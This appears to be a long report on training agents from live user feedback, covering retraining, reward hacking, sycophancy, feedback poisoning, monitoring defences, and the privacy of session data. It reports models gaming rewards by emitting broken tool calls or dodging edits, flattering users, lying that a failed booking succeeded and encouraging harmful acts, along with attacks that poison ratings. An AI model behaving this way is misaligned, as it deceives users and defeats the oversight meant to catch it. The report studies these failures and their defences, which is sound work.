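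Amazon's Nova Forge offers a similar remedy by letting customers mix their data with Amazon's general data. According to VentureBeat, Amazon claims this keeps the model from losing basic skills such as following instructions. A customer can check this claim by testing the base and tuned models on work outside the training set. The customer can also use the tuned model only for the tasks it was trained on and send everything else to the base model.

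A newer general model may outperform the tuned one within months. Zi and Hang propose keeping the tasks, tools and grader and repeating the training on the new base model. That was easy on OpenAI's platform, where customers picked a model from a menu, but those customers will soon need another provider.

A better base model can take fewer steps to retrain. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines on investment analysis. The company's new model, Inkling 2 Small, took 75 training steps to match its predecessor's score after 200, and finished with a higher score.

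Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose companies had replaced a model in a working application, 70% said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering. A company with a tuned model also has to retrain it or accept that it will gradually fall behind. Tuning can still be worthwhile when a company already has a general model that is good enough but wants one that is faster and cheaper, as Cognition did with SWE-check.

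### Cursor's plan to tailor Composer

In March 2026, Cursor said it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training suits this kind of specialisation because the feedback already comes from the people the model should serve. Cursor doesn't appear to have published any results from this work.

The main difficulty is getting enough feedback from one customer. Suppose an update needs 50,000 sessions, as in the earlier example of five billion tokens. A company with 500 engineers who each run ten sessions a day would take ten days to supply them, compared with Cursor's five-hour cycle across all its users. Cursor could train a small adapter, which might need less data, or pool feedback from companies with similar code. It could also turn the customer's sessions into practice tasks and run many attempts at each, to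 get more training from each request.

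## How models and users exploit live feedback

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the work it is supposed to measure. Cursor found two cases of reward hacking while updating Composer from live use. Users can also push a model in a harmful direction through their reactions, by accident or on purpose.

### Broken tool calls

When Composer reads a file or runs a command, it has to write the tool call in a valid format. Cursor's training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to emit a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

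Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on those tasks breaking the call pays better.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
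| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Training makes broken calls more likely only indirectly, because discarded examples never enter the update. It lowers the probability of honest attempts at hard tasks, and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls.

The threshold can also be higher than one half. If the training program subtracts the average reward from each result, a discarded attempt counts as an average one. Suppose 75% of the attempts left in the data succeed, so the average reward is 0.5. The model then scores better by breaking the call on any task where its chance of success is below 75%. As the hardest tasks drop out of the data, the average and the threshold both rise, so breaking the call is the better choice on even more tasks.

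Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. A broken call now earns −1, while an honest attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, which is higher whenever success is possible. The model therefore has no incentive to make broken calls, however hard the task is.

The repair prevents only this one way of avoiding a penalty. Anything else that removes failed sessions from the data would create the same incentive. For example, if a developer ignored sessions in which the user never replied, the model would receive a smaller penalty for an answer that made a dissatisfied user give up than for one that drew a complaint.

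### Clarifying questions instead of edits

Composer's other hack was to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could be penalized for a bad edit but not for a question, which gave no code to judge. This hack was harder to repair because asking a question is often the right thing to do. A quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

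Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. One possible fix is to apply a small penalty to each question and credit the question with the edit that follows.

Suppose the rewards are the same as before and an immediate edit has a 40% chance of success, so it earns −0.2 on average. If the user's answer to a question would raise that chance to 80%, the later edit would earn +0.6 on average, or +0.5 after a penalty of 0.1 for asking. If the answer would leave the chance at 40%, asking first would earn −0.3, which is worse than editing immediately. The model would therefore gain from asking only when the answer raises the edit's average reward by more than 0.1.

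### Whether users catch the hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with hacks in live training. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and object when they can't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor's two cases only partly support this argument. In both, Composer gained from the behaviour even though real users were present and many of them presumably didn't get what they wanted. In one case, the training program discarded the evidence. In the other, Cursor reports finding the problem through monitoring and doesn't mention complaints. The argument works when users notice the harm soon and the reward reflects their objection, as could happen when an edit stops an app from sending email.

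Hidden defects take longer to notice. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but that gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the code, rose by 30%, and code complexity by 41%. Both increases persisted and appeared to slow later work.

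The study covers older models and measures adoption of the whole product, not live training. But a reward based on reactions within an hour would have captured the early burst of progress and missed the later problems.

Users may also notice a problem without giving feedback that developers can train on. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and then used it only for practical tasks. If such people stop rating conversations, a larger share of the remaining ratings will come from users who like being flattered.

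### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is especially hard to detect from feedback because the user may enjoy it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

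The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

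OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

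Wider use exposed the problem quickly, as Cursor's argument would predict. But the A/B test results had been positive, and a system that released updates automatically on such results would have released this one too. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### How strongly ratings reward flattery

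Ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

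The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. When users had acted on the model's words or judgement in ways that didn't reflect their own values, the share of positive ratings was well below average, and many of these users expressed regret. When users had adopted false beliefs, the share was above average. This fits the idea that people penalise harm when they recognise it and may otherwise reward it. But this is only a correlation, and it can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

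*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), however, examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. For each, it took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries.

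Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So people don't always reward flattery, and whether they do depends largely on who is rating and what they are asked to judge. Live feedback probably resembles Chatbot Arena more than the other two datasets, which is a reason for caution.

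In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. The company combined this prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train the chatbot, then compared three versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
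|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished, and in some conversations it did so at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

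At baseline, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. It came with a 16% lower helpfulness score. Users couldn't use a heart to show that an answer was less helpful, so the count could rise while the answers got worse.

Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts can indicate a good conversation, but a model can also earn them by adding goodbyes that don't improve it. A short-term reward that correlates with a long-term one can still be hacked once a model is trained to maximize it.

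### Manipulation learned from simulated users

An earlier experiment showed how extreme this can become when users reward harmful behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, the method that the Qwen Team's Span-KTO builds on.

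In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is a particular danger with agents, because users often see only the agent's report of what it did. In another setting, users talked about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly if it approved, so it learned to encourage them.

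The researchers then changed the drug-use setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details, encouraged them, and behaved normally with almost everyone else. An average over all users would hide this behaviour. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little or not at all after training.

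Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward harmful answers. Their experiment shows that training on user feedback can lead a model to give such answers if some users reward them, but it doesn't measure how often real people do. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A live system often can't identify which users want flattery. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied this by training a model with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

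For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the share of at-fault posters the model sided with rose by 3 to 4 points. Without such users, that share stayed close to its original 34%.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become worse at judging fault or simply readier to take the poster's side. Let H be the share of blameless posters it sided with and F the share of at-fault ones. Then

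d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it takes the poster's side more readily.

The original model sided with 61% of blameless posters (H) and 34% of those at fault (F), which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0 to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes correspond to siding with about 79% of blameless posters and half of those at fault. The model could still tell the two groups apart, but it had lowered its standard for siding with posters in both.

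Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters from flattery. In the models trained with validation-seeking users, the rate of siding with at-fault posters rose by 11 points when the posters asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they did not. When simulated users stated their goals during training, the model mostly flattered those who wanted it, much as in the earlier experiment.

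The main experiment used one small model and simulated users, and covered only personal disputes. A coding agent might similarly become more likely to approve flawed plans from any user because some users dislike disagreement, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Feedback poisoning

Some users may try to change a model for everyone else by consistently approving bad answers, since training on their ratings can make those answers more likely. They need only an ordinary account to do this.

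In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) measured this with a small open model and 2,000 training examples, 10% of them from a simulated attacker. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model also used an insecure setting in 60% of its coding solutions. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

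The attack worked less well when the model had to answer questions in its own words. At the usual amounts of malicious feedback, it still gave normal answers about the invented animal and the financial news. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it the more likely output.

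The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share. In the fake-news test, 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things and so don't cancel them out. If that holds for larger systems, millions of honest users offer less protection than one might expect. But the researchers trained the model directly on unfiltered ratings, and commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

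### Limiting and checking the feedback

Given this result, a developer might limit how many ratings each account can contribute. If 100 malicious ratings are enough, an attacker limited to five per account needs 20 accounts instead of one. The limit has to cover a long period, because with five ratings allowed in every five-hour update cycle, one account could still supply 100 in about four days. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such limits. Limits do little against someone who can create accounts freely, so a developer would also need to look for groups of accounts that rate the same unusual content.

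The Qwen Team's fairness label can keep unreasonable complaints out of training, and a developer could apply the same idea to undeserved praise. Williams and colleagues similarly used another model to remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of making one, and the filter often missed this. Mixing in safety examples did little in the setting where users sought approval for harmful acts, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

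A monitor that reads the agent's actions has more evidence than one that reads only its messages. *The Verification Horizon* tested such a monitor in simulated training on coding tasks. The monitor checked commands, network requests and edits, and penalised rollouts that used suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. Another agent regularly reviewed recent rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

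Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks passed using a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. That is the largest measured effect of any defence here. But the same monitor also counted the shortcuts in the results, so it would have counted any pass with an undetected shortcut as a pass without one. The team hasn't reported a similar test on live feedback.

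Giving user reactions less weight also limits the damage. In Meta's test, cutting the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 left about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and the repeated goodbyes didn't appear. Han and colleagues suggest that future work count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

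Tests kept out of training can catch a hack, but only if they measure the right behaviour. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate scores for users who are right and users who are wrong, including some who ask for honesty. A coding agent could similarly be tested on some tasks where the user's diagnosis is wrong and others where it is right. The developer should also track simple rates, such as how often the agent edits, asks a question or makes an invalid call, since a sudden change may reveal a hack that nobody thought to test for.

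Releasing an update to a small group first limits how many people it can harm. But the GPT-4o update passed this stage because the users in the test liked it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B results look good, and plans to let some volunteers try certain updates early and give direct feedback.

Rollback is harder when updates are frequent. If a problem takes three days to become clear, a model updated every five hours could go through 14 releases in the meantime. The developer therefore needs to keep checkpoints from well before the problem appeared. The developer must also fix the reward and remove the affected sessions from the training data, or the next updates may bring the same behaviour back.

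## Privacy and consent when sessions become training data

Every method that learns from real use depends on stored sessions, which contain whatever the agent read as well as what the user typed. A coding session can include source code, terminal output and the .env files where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. If the agent queried a database to trace a bug, the session may also contain customers' records. Office agents read email, chat and shared documents, so their sessions include text written by colleagues and clients who may not know an agent was involved.

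Secrets appear in session data often enough to matter. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 sessions with a cybersecurity agent. In 1,059 of them (0.46%), the user had pasted a credential, such as a password or access key, into a prompt. One user's GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions. Security testers may handle more credentials than most people, but the count also leaves out any secrets the agent itself found.

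Software can put secrets into a session without the user noticing. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, and found security problems in 520. Leftover debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerable patterns. The skill prints a key to the terminal, the harness copies the terminal's output into the model's context, and the key becomes part of the trace.

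### A breach that began with training traces

Stored traces can leak through anyone with access to them, including suppliers. Cursor shared a storage bucket of coding traces with Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer 2. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained the access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the bucket. The traces were mostly from 2025 and came from users whose settings allowed training.

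A few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to enter some of Cursor's business tools, and from there reached archived source code, customer support emails and summaries of some agent conversations. On 29 October 2026, the attacker used another stolen credential to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. At most 5,000 users could have received it in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor took it down.

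Cursor estimates that the breach exposed API credentials for less than 0.01% of customers and traces for less than 0.05% of users. However, the attacker needed only a few working keys. Cursor had kept the traces for offline analysis, so deleting old ones sooner would also have limited the damage.

Office data has also leaked. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks in October, the second of which reached customers' datasets. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the exposed data included some users' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a digital workspace. Many of those users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

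Clio and differential privacy wouldn't have prevented this, because they protect published summaries and not the stored sessions behind them.

### What the model remembers

Private text can also leak through the model itself. An attacker may try to make the model repeat it, or may test whether a particular text was in the training data. Researchers usually measure the second attack, membership inference, by its AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

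In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same small model and the same 64 maths problems. They matched how many times each method used the problems, then tried to distinguish these problems from 64 others.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Imitation, one pass | 0.661 |
| Imitation, two passes | 0.908 |
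| Reinforcement learning, equivalent to two passes | 0.494 |

Imitation raises the probability the model assigns to the exact words in a reference solution. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the text of the reference solution.

Reinforcement learning still left traces in the model's behaviour. Its success rate rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such changes to test whether a prompt was in the training data. The test measures how often the model solves each prompt before and after training, and how much its answers change. It scored about 0.8 on maths and 0.7 on tool use, but worked less well on prompts the original model could already solve.

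On this evidence, reinforcement learning reveals less about the training text than imitation does, but an outsider with access to the weights can often still tell which tasks a developer used. Neither experiment tried to extract secrets, which agent sessions can contain, unlike maths problems. If an agent finds a customer's password in a file, uses it in a command and completes the task, training makes that whole command more likely, including the password. No published experiment seems to have measured how often a model memorises secrets this way.

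Dai and colleagues conclude that the signal is stronger when the training target depends more on the private text. By that reasoning, the riskiest method is training a model to predict the text of raw sessions, which is probably how the Cursor data was used in Grok 4.5. Training on developers' final edits carries a similar risk, because the model learns to reproduce their code. Training on hints based on a user's message is probably less risky, and training on a plain pass or fail result is the least risky.

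But reinforcement learning can also make a model reveal what it has already memorised. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with email addresses from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. They trained three models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal data, then asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees.

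| Model | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 |

When the researchers also asked for 100 invented addresses, the models never produced any of them, so the models weren't just guessing more freely. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused as often as before, so a test of refusals would have missed the change.

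This matters because developers usually train a model to imitate examples first and then use reinforcement learning. The model could memorize a secret during the first stage, and reinforcement learning could then make it easier to extract. But the experiment covered only email addresses the models had learned in their original training, and nobody appears to have tested the same sequence on agent sessions.

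### How well automatic removal works

Developers try to remove secrets before training, usually with a scanner that searches for known formats. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes the keys easy to find. In each of ten runs, NovaFabric, a system for recording agents' work, removed all 14 credentials that its developers had planted. *NovaFabric* (2026) also withdraws an earlier perfect score because the original test never ran the redaction.

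That result applies to keys in formats the scanner can detect. Passwords made of ordinary words and confidential remarks about colleagues have no format to match. Personal names are also hard to detect because the same word can be a customer's surname or a variable name.

A scanner can also miss an entire file. Foma (2026) describes an export feature in the agent Hermes that left out passwords, logs and session transcripts but included debugging files with complete web requests. One installation had seven of these files, each containing a working access token. Foma argues that software should remove secrets as it records a session, because a later scan finds them only after they have been stored. After its breach, Cursor added secret scanning to its code repositories and extended it to other internal data.

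Asking an agent to anonymise its own session can expose sensitive details, because the model may list them in its hidden reasoning while working out what to delete. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports 62 different API keys in the hidden reasoning of sessions that users had published. Anyone publishing a session should therefore remove the hidden reasoning as well.

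Nobody seems to have published a reliable miss rate for secret scanners on a large and varied collection of agent sessions, but even a very good scanner would miss some secrets. At SWE-Together's yield, making 10,000 tasks takes about 1.03 million sessions. If 0.46% of them contained a pasted credential, that would be about 4,700 sessions, and a scanner that cleaned 99% of those would miss about 47. RealClawBench had people review every package, which would be impractical for a million sessions.

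Developers can reduce the harm from the remaining secrets by asking users to cancel any key the scanner finds, keeping traces for less time and limiting who can copy them. A cancelled key is harmless even if a model has memorised it, but medical records and private messages can't be cancelled.

### What removal costs in realism

Removing private details can also remove the problem the agent was supposed to solve. Some payment services use one prefix for test keys and another for live ones. Suppose a company's payments fail because someone put a test key in the live system. If a scanner replaces both kinds of key with "[REDACTED]", the agent can't see the prefix that would reveal the mistake.

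A better replacement is a fake key with the same prefix and length. The training environment then needs a stand-in payment service that accepts the fake live key and rejects the fake test key, as the real service would. The developer should keep a list of the fakes, or a later scan will report them as leaks.

Replacing customers' names can also remove the bug an agent is meant to fix. If a program crashes on the apostrophe in "O'Brien", changing the name to "User 12" prevents the crash. A realistic substitute such as "O'Connor" would preserve it. But the more of the original data a substitute keeps, the more it may reveal. A rare job title combined with a town and a date can identify someone without a name.

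A model trained to imitate traces full of placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" may also learn to write them into real configuration files.

When no substitute is good enough, the developer has to drop the task, as Lv and colleagues did. Privacy protection therefore removes some of the tasks that are hardest to simulate.

### What coding tools may do with sessions

Cursor users choose whether to turn on Privacy Mode when they create an account. Having it on or off has very different consequences, according to the June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident.

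| | Privacy Mode on | Privacy Mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Training by Cursor | No | Cursor may use code, prompts and editor actions |
| Storage by model providers | None by default, except after an abuse alert | Possible, under each provider's rules |
| Companies that run the models for Cursor | Agreements not to retain data | May store inputs and outputs temporarily |

Cursor applies a team's setting to everyone on the team. In both modes, every request passes through Cursor's servers, even when users supply their own key for another company's model.

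In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, GitHub said it may train on users' data unless they opt out. The code editor Zed, by contrast, promises in its contract that neither it nor its AI providers will train on customers' data unless the customer opts in.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different training rules for individuals and businesses. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that individual users, including those of Claude Code, would choose whether to allow training on their data. It would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they didn't. The change didn't apply to commercial customers. OpenAI's policy that year allowed it to train on individuals' use of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opted out. The policy didn't allow training on business customers' data by default.

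A company that promises not to train on customer data may still store it for a time. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days to support safety work, although several business customers had zero-retention agreements.

Users also depend on what the software does. In July 2026, Grok Build was a SpaceXAI command-line tool, separate from Cursor. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as necessary. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, it sent whole codebases, their version histories and unencrypted .env files without asking or telling users. SpaceXAI later deleted the data, but Axios reports that customers had no clear way to verify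 this.

### What changed for Cursor's users under SpaceX

In February 2026, before the purchase, Cursor's listing in Slack's app directory told users without Privacy Mode that it might store some of their data to improve its product, "but never for third-party training". In July, Cursor announced that it had used its data to train Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, then still a separate company.

These two statements are hard to reconcile, though they don't prove that Cursor broke its promise. Cursor hasn't explained which users' data it included or whether SpaceXAI could see the data during training. SpaceX has owned Cursor since August, so a promise about third parties may no longer cover SpaceX.

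ConductAtlas, an automated log of changes to companies' terms, recorded two edits to Cursor's data policy. In July, Cursor removed the names of the outside companies that run its models, including Fireworks, and added SpaceXAI to the providers whose own retention rules users should check. On 29 August, two weeks after the purchase, Cursor removed an explanation of how it handles readable code while indexing a codebase. The earlier version had promised that this code would cease to exist after each request. Users now have one less commitment to hold Cursor to, though the removal doesn't show that its practice changed.

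The September version kept the main commitment, which ruled out training on the data of Privacy Mode users. An answer to yu-iskw on Cursor's forum, in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, extended this to Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal agent. The answer ruled out training by Cursor or any model provider, including xAI, when people use Grok Bot through a Cursor account with Privacy Mode on.

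Companies can still release products before publishing data terms for them. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reported on 18 August that Cursor had turned on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing data terms for it. Separately, The Information reports that in the weeks before Grok Bot's August launch, Cursor staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, though the investigation itself doesn't prove that it had.

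### Purpose, consent and deletion in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a session contains information about an identifiable person. The GDPR usually doesn't cover source code with no such information, although contracts and trade secret law may still protect that code.

A company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose and can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Someone who pastes a customer's record into an agent to fix a bug has provided it for that repair. Training on the record for the toolmaker's own benefit is a new purpose, and the toolmaker needs its own legal basis for it.

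Consent is one possible basis, but the user has to give it through a clear action. Silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count, so a company that trains by default can't treat users' failure to opt out as consent. It would more likely rely on "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that it has a lawful interest in training, that it needs the personal data for that interest, and that people's rights don't outweigh it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that this basis can cover developing AI models in some cases.

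The balancing test is harder to pass for people who never used the product. Suppose Dana's manager asks an agent to summarise a chat in which Dana mentions an illness. The manager can't consent on Dana's behalf, and Dana probably wouldn't expect a software company to train on that message. The GDPR also gives health information extra protection, so a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to use it.

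A company that obtains personal data from someone other than the person it describes must normally inform that person, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A toolmaker may not know who appears in its traces, and searching them to find out would require processing more private data. Removing third parties' details before training is therefore more practical than contacting each person afterwards, but mistakes by the scanner that removes them then become a legal problem as well as a technical one.

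Deletion gets harder at each stage of training. A developer can delete the original session fairly easily, but it also has to find any practice task built from that session, any recorded service responses and every backup. Even then, the model may still retain the text. Under the Board's opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. In serious cases, regulators could order a developer to delete a model.

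Cursor removed its own codebase from the data for future models, but this didn't change Grok 4.5. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint would remove one session's influence, but few developers would do that for a single request. Removal is easier when each customer has a separate adapter, because the developer can delete that adapter and keep the base model.

### When an employer supplies the sessions

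Some of the training data described earlier came from the developers' own staff, including the Qwen Team's sessions and Tencent's code edits. These employers could collect realistic work without asking outside customers to share anything.

Employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer wants to use their work sessions as training data. European regulators generally don't regard consent as freely given when saying no could harm someone's position at work, so the employer usually needs another legal basis. It also has to tell staff what it records and why.

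A company that collects sessions only to improve an agent could easily use them later to evaluate its staff. The Qwen Team's judge labels complaints, misunderstandings and unreasonable feedback, and a manager could use similar labels to rank engineers. Nothing suggests that Alibaba did this. An employer could prevent it by removing names before analysis and barring managers from the raw sessions. Staff who fear such monitoring may stop asking basic questions, which would make the training data less realistic.

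People can lose control of these records after they leave a company. The archive that cielo24 sold presumably included messages from former staff and outside clients. Anonymising the messages is difficult because colleagues can often recognise one another from a project or an old argument.

### How opt-outs skew the remaining data

Privacy settings also affect what a model learns. *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, quotes the company as saying more than half of its users had Privacy Mode on. Because one setting covers a whole team, a single administrator can remove thousands of engineers from the data.

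The users who remain are unlikely to be a random sample. In this invented example, companies and individuals produce equal numbers of sessions, but companies are much less willing to share them.

| | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sessions | 50% | 50% |
| Sessions available for training | 10% | 60% |
| Share of the training data | 14% | 86% |
| Sessions that use internal services | 40% | 5% |

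Internal services appear in 22.5% of all sessions but only 10% of the training data. An agent trained on this data would get less than half the practice it needs with internal services.

The developer could restore the 50–50 split by giving each company session a weight of 3.5 and each individual session a weight of 0.58. Weighting makes estimates less precise, because relatively few company sessions then carry half the total weight. The 10,000 weighted sessions provide about as much information as 4,900 sessions from an unbiased sample.

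Reweighting also assumes that the companies that share data resemble those that don't. If the sharing companies use internal services in only 20% of their sessions, the weighted figure is 12.5%, still far below the true 22.5%.

A developer could ask customers who refuse to let their sessions be used for training to share private statistics instead, such as how often their staff use each type of tool. These would show which tasks are missing from the training data without releasing any sessions. The developer would then have to build those tasks itself, or train inside the customer's own systems.
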